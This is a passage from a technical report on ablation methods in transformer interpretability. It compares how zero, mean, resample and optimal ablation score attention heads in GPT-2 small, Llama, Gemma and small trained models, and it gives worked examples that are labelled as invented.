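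There is no formula for the constant in a real model. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. For GPT-2 small this means fitting 64 numbers per head, or 9,216 for a full sweep. If the search stops short of the minimum, the score is slightly too high. If there are few texts, the constant may fit their peculiarities and make the score too low, so fitting on one set of texts and measuring on another is safer.

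Fitting the constant can also cause the rest of the model to compensate for the ablated head. A later head might be able to do the same job but stay inactive unless the residual stream contains a particular vector. Gradient descent can find that vector and switch the later head on. The ablated head's score would then be close to zero, even though that head does the whole job in the intact model. This is acceptable if the question is how well the model could perform without the head, as it is for Li and Janson, but it is a serious fault if the question is what the head contributes when the model runs normally.

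Optimal ablation also depends on the reference distribution. For the head that writes 1 at repeated tokens, the best constant at the second "John" on the task's own sentences is 1, so the head scores zero, as it does under mean ablation. The constant does not distinguish one sentence from another, but it still signals that a name has repeated, which the model needs in every sentence.

### Is one method best?

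Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the right way to measure importance, and the proof supports them if importance means the least damage that losing the head's information can cause. Miller and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct method because they think the method partly determines which task is being studied. They suggest zero ablation for finding everything GPT-2 needs to complete the sentence with the right name, including the mechanism that makes it output a name at all. They suggest mean ablation for finding how it selects between names when the context requires one.

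Miller and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that they could check against a known answer, because a compiler called Tracr had turned a short program directly into its weights. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and the model's one working head needs the position of each token to do this. Position is the same in every text, so resampling the connection that carries it changes nothing, while zeroing the connection removes it. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit but used resampling to search for the circuit, and their three search algorithms failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit, and made all the algorithms work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

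In an online discussion of these results, one commenter argued that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and that zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. One author agreed, and also accepted another objection, that a mean over general web text should reveal the mechanism for outputting a name just as well as zero ablation does, so "mean ablation" is underspecified until someone names the dataset. Some apparent disputes between zero and mean ablation are therefore about the choice of reference distribution.

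A commenter also asked whether mean ablation is ever more than a lower-compute substitute for resampling. The author replied that the two take about the same compute and that resampling pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. The commenter had been thinking of averaging the model's output over every possible replacement, which does take more compute. Mean ablation is still a poor substitute for that average when the changes are large. In the athlete example, the two scores are 1.09 and 3.33 nats.

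Other guidance favours matched prompts where they are available. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zero ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend matched prompts, but they compared this method with adding random noise to the token embeddings, not with zero or mean ablation. They corrupted the repeated name in 500 prompts, then restored one head's output at a time to measure how much of GPT-2 small's performance returned. Different heads appeared important under the two kinds of corruption. With noise, L0H10 appeared to harm performance, although other evidence suggests that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Its normal attention pattern had largely disappeared in the noisy runs.

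That result shows that abnormal activations can reverse a head's apparent role. It is only indirect evidence against zeroing, because noise in the embeddings disturbs every later component, while a zero-ablation sweep alters one head's output at a time. Pochinkov and colleagues compared four simple methods (zero, mean, resample and peak ablation) and found that the one that degraded performance least varied with the model and the experimental conditions.

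The case for zeroing is strongest when no good reference distribution exists, which is one reason Park and colleagues used it on open-ended mathematics problems. Zero ablation requires no dataset and no fitting. But lacking a matched set rules out only counterfactual ablation and template means. A researcher can still average a head's output over any large sample of the model's own solutions, and that mean may be closer to the head's normal output than zero is.

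Zeroing can also be hard to interpret when it doesn't cause a collapse. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues tested, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on one set of competition problems from 40.0% to 53.3% and lowered it on another from 81.9% to 78.3%. As with the smaller model, losing the heads' constant output may account for part of these changes.

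## How far do the methods disagree on the same heads?

Zero and mean ablation usually agree about the few heads that matter most for a task. They disagree much more about heads with small scores, where zeroing can do several times as much damage as mean ablation. The evidence has gaps because most studies that try both methods publish averages, correlations or results for groups of heads instead of a score for every head.

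### A two-layer model during training

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, and the University of Melbourne compared zero, mean and resample ablation on all 16 heads of a two-layer attention-only model throughout training. For resampling, they replaced each head's output on a text with its output on the adjacent text in a batch of 25.

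For most heads, the methods give scores that rise and fall at the same points in training. The scores of the two previous-token heads, L0H1 and L0H4, and the induction head L1H7 rise during the stage when induction heads form. The other induction head, L1H6, is harder to tell apart from the rest of its layer. L0H0 scores unusually high for much of training. It seems to begin as a head that attends to whitespace, and its score later settles near those of similar heads.

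The methods clearly disagree on only one head, L1H3. Its zero-ablation score peaks temporarily just after the model learns common short sequences of tokens and just before previous-token heads develop. Its scores under mean and resample ablation don't have this peak. Only zero ablation removes the constant part of a head's output, so L1H3 probably wrote a large constant for a while, or the rest of the model briefly depended on that constant. Measuring the head's mean output at those points in training would test this inference. The methods differ less on L0H5, which attends to the current token. Its score rises and then falls under all three methods, but most sharply under resampling.

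The researchers concluded that resampling separated the types of head most clearly. At the end of training, it also ranked the heads in nearly the same order as their own measure of a head's complexity, which is based on how much the loss rises when they perturb the head's weights. But they used mean ablation by default because they considered the practical differences small.

Two methods can produce curves with the same shape and still rank the heads differently. Suppose one head's score doubles during training from 0.02 to 0.04 nats under mean ablation and from 0.06 to 0.12 under zero ablation. A second head's score doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 under mean ablation and from 0.044 to 0.088 under zero ablation. Both scores double under both methods, but the second head ranks higher under mean ablation and the first ranks higher under zero ablation. The comparison is good evidence that the methods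 agree about when heads become important, but weaker evidence that they agree about which heads are most important.

### GPT-2 small on one task

Rankings are easier to compare in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson used their usual divergence score to score all 144 heads and the 12 MLP blocks on Wang and colleagues' indirect-object task. Their benchmark was counterfactual ablation, using prompts with random names in place of the original ones.

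| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this method's score (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

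A rank correlation is easier to picture as the chance that two methods put a random pair of components in the same order, which would be 50% by guessing. If these are Spearman correlations and the scores roughly follow a bell curve after a suitable rescaling, counterfactual ablation agrees with zero ablation on about 71% of pairs, with mean ablation on 82% and with optimal ablation on 87%.

Part of mean ablation's advantage over zero ablation comes from using counterfactual ablation as the benchmark. Changing the names in a prompt leaves its grammar and layout alone, so counterfactual ablation mostly measures whether a component carries information about the names. Li and Janson took their means over 20,000 prompts from the same task, with a separate mean for each position, so mean ablation also preserves much of what the prompts have in common, while zeroing removes all of it. The correlation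 of 0.590 therefore shows that zero ablation is a poor way to find the components that carry information about the names, but not that the other components with high zero-ablation scores are unimportant to GPT-2.

Nor do these correlations determine how closely zero and mean ablation agree with *each other*. If two rankings have correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

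$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

The values for zero and mean ablation, 0.590 and 0.825, give a range of 0.03 to 0.94, so the two rankings can't be identical but could be very similar or almost unrelated. For mean and resample ablation the range is 0.37 to 1, which allows the identical rankings that the small-change approximation predicts.

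### How large the differences in score are

The last column of the table compares each method with optimal ablation. For the median component, the score is about nine times the optimal score under zero ablation, 5.6 times under resample ablation and three times under mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore gives a typical component roughly three times the score that mean ablation does. This comparison is approximate because the median for each method may fall on a different component.

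The averages give a different impression. The average zero-ablation score is only 1.44 times the average mean-ablation score. Components with large scores dominate an average, so the two methods must be closer, in proportion, for the components that matter most. An invented example shows how this can happen when zeroing adds the cost of a missing constant to each head's mean-ablation score:

| Head | Mean-ablation score (nats) | Cost of losing the constant (nats) | Zero-ablation score (nats) |
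|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The first head's score rises by less than a tenth, so it stays at the top by a wide margin. The third head's score rises sixfold and overtakes the second's. Most heads in a real sweep have small scores, and a rank correlation gives every head the same weight, so the correlation can be low even when both methods give the same heads the highest scores. This wouldn't happen if heads with large constants also tended to process the text most actively, but the figures from GPT-2 small suggest that the two properties are at least partly separate.

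The difference between resample and mean ablation also fits the earlier approximation, under which resampling does twice as much damage. The ratio is about 1.9 for a typical component in GPT-2 small and 1.4 for the averages, which depend mostly on the components with large scores. That makes sense if the approximation is accurate for small effects but not for large ones.

The choice of prompts can widen or narrow this gap. Li and Janson contrast the indirect-object prompts, which come from several templates, with a task in which every prompt has the form "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" and the model completes the second year. On the year task, two random prompts differ only in the noun and the years, so a resampled output still fits most of the sentence. On the indirect-object task, a random prompt may have a different word at nearly every position. When Li and Janson ablated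 everything outside a circuit, resampling did relatively little damage on the year task and much more on the indirect-object task. Resampling from general web text should give something closer to the second result, since two random passages have almost nothing in common position by position.

In the same table, counterfactual ablation's scores are only about 12% higher than the optimal ones at the median, but its average score is more than eight times as high. A few components must account for most of that gap. Two faults described earlier could contribute. Counterfactual outputs can carry wrong names, and fitted constants can help the rest of the model compensate.

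The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters when shrinking a model. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, look for the smallest part of GPT-2 small that can do a single task. They report "disastrous results" from deleting everything outside a circuit found by existing automatic methods. Deleting a component has the same effect as zeroing it, whereas circuit searches usually replace the other components' outputs with substitute values. Their own procedure works backwards from the last layer and permanently removes a component if ablating it barely changes the predictions. With mean ablation, it keeps the component's average output as a bias. Each decision depends on which components have already been removed, so a head that looks dispensable in an ordinary sweep may be necessary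 once other heads are missing.

### Groups of heads in larger models

Zero and mean ablation agree closely in a test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used zero ablation to find five heads that matter for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Zeroing these heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing their outputs with their means lowered it by 36.3. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6. On simpler arithmetic, zero and mean ablation of the selected heads lowered accuracy by 60.2 and 55.4 points, and on general tests of language and knowledge both lowered it by 1.0 point. The results varied by about 6 points between random samples of the data, so the difference between the methods on word problems could easily be chance.

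Two of the heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the damage. Bair and colleagues cite earlier research finding that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A head that passes on a number has to write something different for each number, and averaging its output over many problems loses the information about which number is in the current one. The two methods probably agree here because nearly all of what these heads contribute is in the part of their output that varies between problems, which both methods remove.

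Bair and colleagues excluded from their test the heads most likely to produce a disagreement. They call these universal heads, because zeroing any of them damages performance on almost everything. Zeroing L1H29 alone lowers scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general tests, and makes the model repeat a single sentence or print endless backticks. Another universal head, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the special token at the beginning of the text, so its output is probably close to constant. Bair and colleagues report mean ablation only for the five mathematics heads, so these results are as ambiguous as the collapse that Park and colleagues caused by zeroing heads identified with trivia questions.

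A study of smaller Llama models gives more mixed results. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama 3.2 uses to classify a text as positive, negative or neutral in Indonesian and four related languages. They found a circuit of about 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 53 of the 672 in the 3-billion-parameter model. They compared each circuit with other sets of the same size, including random heads from outside the circuit and heads that their method rated almost irrelevant.

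They tested each set twice, first ablating it and measuring the loss of accuracy, then keeping it and ablating every other head. The table gives the results as percentages of the intact model's accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

| Model and set | Lost when ablating the set: mean | Lost when ablating the set: zero | Retained when keeping only the set: mean | Retained when keeping only the set: zero |
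|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, circuit | 37.3 | 34.6 | 89.1 | 56.7 |
| 1B, random | 13.9 | 19.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 |
| 1B, almost irrelevant | 3.4 | 3.8 | 61.1 | 43.9 |
| 3B, circuit | 29.9 | 16.0 | 90.9 | 64.0 |
| 3B, random | 3.1 | −1.8 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| 3B, almost irrelevant | 5.8 | 5.6 | 62.1 | 69.9 |

When they ablated the sets themselves, the circuit did the most damage under both methods, but the size of the effect varied more between methods. Zero-ablating the circuit in the larger model reduced accuracy only about half as much as mean-ablating it, so zero ablation isn't always the harsher method, although Nur'aini and colleagues describe it as harsher.

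In the second test, the larger model kept 91% of its accuracy under mean ablation when only the circuit was intact, far more than with any other set of heads. Under zero ablation, it did better with the almost irrelevant heads intact than with the circuit. This test ablates more than 600 heads at once, so zero ablation removes any constants they write. Mean ablation preserves those constants, and because the means came from Indonesian sentiment prompts, it could also preserve anything the heads write on every such prompt, such as a signal to answer with a label. Nur'aini and colleagues give more weight to the first test, arguing that accuracy can survive the second because of redundancy or because the ablation removes interfering heads.

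Each group found a larger effect with the method it had used to choose its heads. Bair and colleagues searched with zero ablation, and zeroing did slightly more damage. Nur'aini and colleagues pruned their circuit using mean ablation, and mean ablation did more damage. Selection alone would produce some of this difference, because the top heads under one method tend to include some that rank highly because of that method's quirks. Testing the top heads from a zero-ablation search with mean ablation can also expose only false positives, not heads that only a mean-ablation search would have found.

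The contrast between groups also varied with the method in the experiments by Park and colleagues, described earlier. Their pilot and main experiment had different baselines, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't show the methods ranking the groups in opposite orders.

### Random selections

Zero and mean ablation differ little when researchers randomly choose what to ablate. Pochinkov and colleagues found this in Mistral 7B and two other language models, Meta's OPT 1.3B and RoBERTa Large, which fills in missing words. When they ablated half of the entries in the heads' short vectors, zeroing raised the loss by 10% to 12% more than mean ablation did in all three models.

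| Model | Intact loss | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 to 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 to 5.88 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 to 10.09 |

The results varied about as much between random selections of entries as between zero and mean ablation, so even the direction of the difference between the two methods is uncertain in any one model. In an image model, zero and mean ablation gave nearly the same results. Resampling from artificial text was much worse in every language model.

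These results are compatible with the much larger differences in GPT-2 small. A random selection mixes entries from every head, so it behaves like the average in the GPT-2 small table, where the methods differed modestly, rather than like the typical component, where they differed about threefold.

The order changed when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of the entries. Zeroing then did slightly less damage than mean ablation in Mistral (a loss of 6.75 against 6.87) and in RoBERTa (12.99 against 13.31). Resampling from random tokens did the least damage in RoBERTa, with a loss of 11.32. But guessing uniformly over RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so every method left the model worse than guessing. Comparisons between methods at that point have little bearing on what the heads normally do.

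### One head and an internal feature

The most extreme disagreement is over a single head, on a measure other than loss. In 2026 a hobbyist using a consumer graphics card tested Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The hobbyist used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the residual stream into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable property of the text. One feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The hobbyist wanted to find which head in that layer drives the feature, using 2,000 artificial sequences in which a pair of tokens appears and the first token then recurs.

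| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature: zero ablation | Change in the feature: mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation clearly identifies head 3 as the important head for the feature. Under mean ablation, none of these heads is needed for the feature, and the largest change comes from head 2, which zero ablation had ruled out. The methods agreed on a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing. Ablating head 6 with either method reduced that feature by about 30%. Head 6 also had the largest effect of any head in the layer on whether the model completed the sequences correctly.

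The experiment covers one layer of one model and doesn't include resampling. The measure may also explain much of the disagreement. The autoencoder's input is the residual stream at the end of layer 12, so only that layer's MLP lies between the head and the feature. Suppose the feature's activation equals the head's output, which is 1 on half of the texts and 3 on the other half, for an average of 2. Zeroing the head lowers the average to 0, a fall of 100%. Mean ablation sets the output to 2 on every text, so the average stays at 2, even though the activation no longer differs between the two halves.

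Mean ablation is therefore almost guaranteed to change the feature's mean activation very little if the feature responds linearly and the mean covers the same positions at which the researcher reads the feature, so a small change doesn't show that the head is irrelevant. It would be better to measure how well the feature's activation after ablation tracks its original activation from text to text. In the simple example, that relationship disappears completely under both methods, so both would correctly identify the head as the source of the feature.

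Zero ablation has the opposite problem with an internal feature. Removing a constant $\mu$ shifts a linear feature in proportion to $\mu$, while the increase in loss, at least for small changes, grows with the square of $\mu$. Cutting the constant to a tenth of its size therefore cuts the shift in the feature to a tenth but the increase in loss to a hundredth, so removing a modest constant can change a feature a lot and the loss very little. The methods therefore probably disagree more often about features than about loss, although one experiment is too little to confirm this.

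### Testing whether the constant is responsible

In most of these cases, a head's constant output is the suspected cause of the disagreement, but the evidence is indirect. A researcher can test it by removing *only* the constant, which takes one more sweep. The replacement is the head's own output on the same text minus its mean:

```python
z[:, :, head, :] = h - h.mean(dim=(0, 1))   # remove only the constant
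```

This test keeps all of the head's output that depends on the text. Head A from the earlier example, which writes a nearly constant 3, would score 0.9 nats, while head B, whose output averages zero, would score 0. For small changes, the score should equal the difference between the head's zero-ablation and mean-ablation scores.

If the score from removing only the constant part of a head's output matches the gap between its zero-ablation and mean-ablation scores, the constant accounts for the disagreement. If the constant-only score is much lower than the gap, removing both parts of the output does more damage than the two separate losses added together, as would happen if later components could compensate for losing either part but not both. For L1H3 in the two-layer model, running this test at the temporary peak would show whether the constant alone produced it. For the universal heads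 in Llama 3.1 8B, it would show how much of the 81-point drop comes from losing a fixed vector that a bias could have supplied.

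## How should the scores be read across layers?

L0H31 and L1H29, the two universal heads described above, are in the first two of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. High scores are common in the early layers of small models too. This may be because early heads do the most important work, but zeroing an early head can also do more damage for reasons that have little to do with what the head computes.

### Three published sweeps

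*Marginals Before Conditionals* shows the clearest early-layer pattern. Its model has four layers of four heads and about 600,000 parameters. It reads a six-character string and a two-character selector, then outputs a four-character target. Each string has $K$ possible targets, and the selector determines which one is right. A model that uses only the string can do no better than assign equal probability to the $K$ targets, which gives a loss of $\ln K$ (2.30 nats for $K = 10$ and 3.00 nats for $K = 20$). During training, the loss stays near this value, often for thousands of steps, and then drops almost to zero.

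| Head zeroed | Before the drop (nats) | During the drop (nats) | After the drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H3, $K = 10$ | 0.019 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| Other first-layer heads, $K = 10$ | 0.012 or less | 1.27 to 1.30 | 3.13 to 3.37 |
| L0H3, $K = 20$ | 0.022 | 1.72 | 3.69 |
| Other first-layer heads, $K = 20$ | 0.015 or less | 1.03 to 1.07 | 3.28 to 3.61 |

During the drop, second-layer heads score only 0.10 to 0.14 nats, about a tenth as much as first-layer heads. The paper lists only the top heads at each stage, so it doesn't show how the last two layers compare. L0H3 has the highest score throughout, and the paper concludes that it is the first head to specialise in passing on the selector. That is plausible for $K = 20$, where its lead during the drop is 0.65 nats. For $K = 10$ the lead is only 0.11 nats, and the sweep covers a single training run.

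Early layers don't dominate in every model. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) zero-ablated heads in a transformer of similar size that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions in a particle accelerator. The two classes are jets from top quarks and background jets from light quarks and gluons. The sweep covers four layers of four heads, which are followed by two more attention layers that produce the classification. A head's score is the fall in $\log p_{\text{top}} - \log p_{\text{background}}$ when it is zeroed, averaged over 5,000 top-quark jets and five training runs.

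L0H1 scores 1.491 and L1H3 scores 1.469, each with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the highest-scoring heads in the first two layers score about the same. The next four heads are L0H2, L1H0, L1H1 and L3H3. L3H3, in the fourth layer, therefore outranks two first-layer heads, L0H0 and L0H3.

Rai and Ganguly count four heads as not significant: L2H0, L2H1, L2H2 and L3H1, all in the last two layers of the sweep. Including L2H0 is doubtful because its score, −0.113 with a standard deviation of 0.054, is slightly more than two standard deviations below zero.

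In GPT-2 small, zeroing one first-layer head, L0H10, raises the loss on ordinary text much more than zeroing most other heads. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, zeroed each of the 144 heads and measured the loss on a 41-sentence Hans Christian Andersen story. Zeroing L0H10 raised the loss from 5.47 to 7.27 bits per token, an ablation score of 1.25 nats. For 95% of heads, the loss changed by less than 0.1 bits, or about 0.07 nats. Ryu's histogram doesn't label the other heads by layer, so it doesn't show how the scores vary across layers.

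An early head can rank near the top of sweeps for quite different tasks without being specific to any of them. Ryu was looking for heads that make "shattered" more predictable after "plate" than after "letter". Zeroing L0H10 sharply reduced this difference, but it also raised the surprise at the verb by 2.79 bits on average, whichever noun preceded it. Zeroing 18 random heads together raised it by only 1.89 bits. Ryu concluded that L0H10 helps with prediction in general. Huang's copying experiment, described earlier, also put L0H10 among the top five heads in GPT-2 small.

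### A second method on the jet classifier

Rai and Ganguly also tested their top six heads by patching. They replaced the particles in each jet with those of another jet, then restored one head's output from the original jet and measured how much of the original logit difference came back, with 1 meaning full recovery. They call this a direct effect, but later components can still respond to the restored output, so in this report's terms it is closer to a total effect.

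L0H1 and L1H3 tied under zero ablation, but their recoveries have opposite signs, +4.25 and −2.48. L3H3 has a recovery of +0.71, while L0H2 and the other two second-layer heads have negative recoveries. Rai and Ganguly infer that L0H1 is a source of information, the second-layer heads relay it, and L3H3 reads out the result. The signs stayed the same when they exchanged whole jets instead of particles.

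The recovery figures are hard to interpret, though. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the original jets and 0.089 on the altered ones, a gap of 0.068. Recovery is a head's shift divided by this small gap, so even modest shifts give large values. L0H1's recovery of 4.25 corresponds to a shift of about 0.29, compared with 1.49 when the head is zeroed. Top-quark jets alone have an average logit difference of about 3.7, so an average near zero suggests that the patching sample included both classes. If it did, recovery measures how much a head shifts the model towards answering "top" in general, not how much it helps the model tell the classes apart.

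Their measurements of one head's effect on another are easier to use. Restoring L0H1 changes L3H3's output vector by a length of 1.35. Restoring L0H2 changes it by 0.86, and restoring any of the three second-layer heads changes it by 0.68 to 0.75. The earlier heads therefore affect L3H3 more, though these figures don't show why. A change in a later head's output also may not affect the classification.

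### Why early heads tend to score higher

An early head's output reaches more components than a late head's. In a model with four layers of four heads plus MLPs, a first-layer head's output reaches 12 later heads and four MLPs, while a last-layer head's output reaches one MLP. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head's output reaches 132 heads and 12 MLPs, and a last-layer head's output still reaches only one MLP. If many of those components use an early head's output, a high score correctly reflects the head's function.

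First-layer heads may also supply information that nothing else supplies. Before the first attention layer, each position has information only about its own token and perhaps that token's place in the text. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, the model begins its answer at a separator token, and only attention heads can bring the string and the selector there. Later heads can build on what first-layer heads have gathered, but if an earlier head fails to combine certain tokens, later heads have to combine them themselves.

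Results from the jet classifier give some support to this explanation. Rai and Ganguly trained a simple classifier on its residual stream at each depth and measured the AUC, the probability that the simple classifier scores a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Most of the gain came in the first layer, where the AUC rose from 0.918 on the particle embeddings to 0.971. It rose only to 0.977 over the next three layers.

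But the second layer adds only 0.003, and L1H3 scores as high as any first-layer head. New information that a simple classifier can read can't explain that score. The head may instead help put existing information into a form that later layers use. The form clearly matters in this model. Its own final classifier, applied directly to the stream after the fourth layer, has an AUC of 0.111, far worse than guessing, while the newly trained classifier gets 0.977 from the same vectors. Part of L1H3's score could also come from the disruption caused by setting its output to zero.

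An early head can score higher than a later head that does equally important work because of size. The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so a write of the same length is a larger share of the stream early on. In the earlier example, removing a vector of length 3 scaled up the rest of the stream, of length 4, by 25%. If the rest had length 12, the increase would be only 3%. This effect acts only through the layers before the final normalization, because by then both writes are part of the same long stream and equal lengths are equal shares.

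An abnormal vector also passes through more layers if it enters early. Each later layer reads the disturbed stream and may add to the disturbance or cancel part of it. If every layer adds 20% of the disturbance it reads, the total grows by a factor of 1.7 over three layers and 7.4 over eleven. If every layer instead cancelled 10%, only 31% would remain after eleven layers, which would lower the scores of early heads.

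A high score for an early head can reflect four factors. The number of components that use the head's output and the lack of another source for its information concern the head's function. The length of the residual stream and the spread of an abnormal input concern how the rest of the model reacts to zeroing. In the jet classifier, a head's layer alone doesn't determine its rank, since L3H3 outranks two heads three layers earlier.

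The scores in *Marginals Before Conditionals* after the drop are harder to explain. A model that lost only the selector could still guess evenly among the $K$ targets, which would raise the loss by at most $\ln K$. Zeroing any first-layer head raises it by 0.8 to 1.4 nats more than that for $K = 10$, and by 0.3 to 0.7 nats more for $K = 20$. So zeroing a head must either remove information about the string as well or make the model confidently wrong. The paper warns that zeroing gives later layers out-of-distribution inputs and leaves mean ablation to future work. Without mean ablation, we can't tell how much of the tenfold gap between the first two layers is due to a difference in function.

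### A procedure for reading the grid

An invented example shows how to separate some of these explanations. Suppose a language model has three layers of four heads, with MLPs. Each cell below gives a head's score in nats under zero ablation, then under mean ablation, then under mean ablation with every attention pattern fixed at its value from the intact run. **All the numbers are invented.**

| | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
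|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.62 / 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.07 / 0.06 | 1.30 / 0.78 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.09 / 0.08 |
| Layer 1 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Layer 2 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.28 / 0.28 |

1. **Compare heads within each layer.** Ranking all twelve zero-ablation scores together puts the whole first layer on top. Within layers, one head stands out in each: L0H2, L1H1 and L2H3. Heads in the same layer read the same stream and have the same number of layers after them, so neither can explain why one scores higher than another. The size of their outputs still can. Huang's layer-matched controls apply the same reasoning to a set of heads.

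2. **Repeat the sweep with mean ablation and see which layers shrink.** The other three first-layer heads lose about 85% of their scores, while L1H1 loses 9%. Most of the first layer's apparent importance came from constant outputs. L0H2 also loses about 0.5 nats, but the remaining 0.78 is still the highest score in the grid.

3. **Freeze the attention patterns.** L0H2 drops from 0.78 to 0.12, so most of its effect depends on where later heads attend, as with a previous-token head. L1H1 barely changes. It affects the prediction mainly through the unembedding, the MLPs or the values of later heads.

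4. **Repeat over seeds and checkpoints.** A pattern from one trained model may be an accident of that run or of the moment in training.

Comparing scores within a layer can hide important heads. If every first-layer head does essential work, as may be true at the end of training in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, none will stand out. Mean ablation helps to distinguish that case from the invented one, because the whole layer's scores would stay high if its heads were essential. The test isn't conclusive, since a mean can also be an unusual input for later layers. In the two-layer model discussed earlier, L0H0's unusually high scores followed much the same curve under all three methods, so a missing constant probably doesn't explain them.

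The third set of scores includes a check on the code. Layer 2 is the last layer, so ablating one of its heads can't change the attention of any later head, and freezing the patterns must leave the layer 2 row exactly as it was. Step 3 also needs to keep the replacement the same. Going straight from ordinary zero ablation to mean ablation with frozen patterns would change two things at once, and it would be unclear what caused L0H2's fall from 1.30 to 0.12.

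### Repeating the sweep over seeds

Averaging each head's score over several training runs can erase the pattern, because head numbers are arbitrary. Exchanging two heads in a layer, along with their weights, gives a model that makes exactly the same predictions. Suppose three runs of the invented model give these mean-ablation scores for the first layer:

| | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
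| Run 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Run 2 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Run 3 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average by head number | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Every run has one important head and three minor ones, but averaging the scores across runs makes three heads look moderately important. Sorting the scores within each run before averaging gives 0.78, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07, which matches the pattern in the individual runs. However, sorting would make the top score look higher than the rest even if the scores were pure noise. Matching heads across runs by what they do, for instance by where they attend, is safer.

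Rai and Ganguly averaged the scores by head number and found that the same six heads led in all five runs. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.050 and 0.056 for every head. Rai and Ganguly take this stability as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the random starting weights. But head numbers are arbitrary, so with independent starts, different numbers should lead in each run and the averages should vary a great deal. The runs may not have been independent, for example because they shared initial weights. If so, they provide little evidence about what a fresh start would produce.

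### Repeating the sweep over checkpoints

The point in training at which a sweep is run can change the result more than anything else. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, L0H3's score rises from 0.02 to more than 3.6 nats over training. A head with a low score early in training may already write something that no later component has learned to use, so the low score doesn't show that the head is idle.

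Runs may not be comparable at the same step number. In one setting with $K = 36$, *Marginals Before Conditionals* reports that three runs took 10,867 steps on average to reach the drop in loss, with a standard deviation of 3,349. At step 10,000, one run could be before the drop and another after it. Averaging scores of 0.02 and 3.6 nats would give 1.8, which describes neither model. Comparing runs at the same stage, such as when the loss has fallen to half its plateau value, avoids this problem.

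The head that matters most in a layer can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads in Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters, and tested how well the model distinguished the meanings of ambiguous words. Ablating head 1 in layer 3 hurt performance earlier in training, while ablating head 2 in the same layer hurt it later. A sweep of only the final model would not show that head 1 had once mattered more.

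### Why single scores can't predict the cost of a whole layer

The scores in a row of the grid don't add up to the increase in loss from ablating the whole layer. In the first layer of the model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the individual scores of the four candidate heads on general text add up to 0.068 nats, but zeroing the four together raises the loss by 0.117 nats. Zeroing all 16 heads in the layer raises it by 2.257 nats. Even if each of the other 12 heads scored as high as the highest of these four, the individual scores would add up to only 0.48 nats.

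The small-change approximation from earlier shows what is missing. Heads in one layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point, so zeroing a set of them removes the sum of their outputs. If $H$ is again the curvature, the cost is

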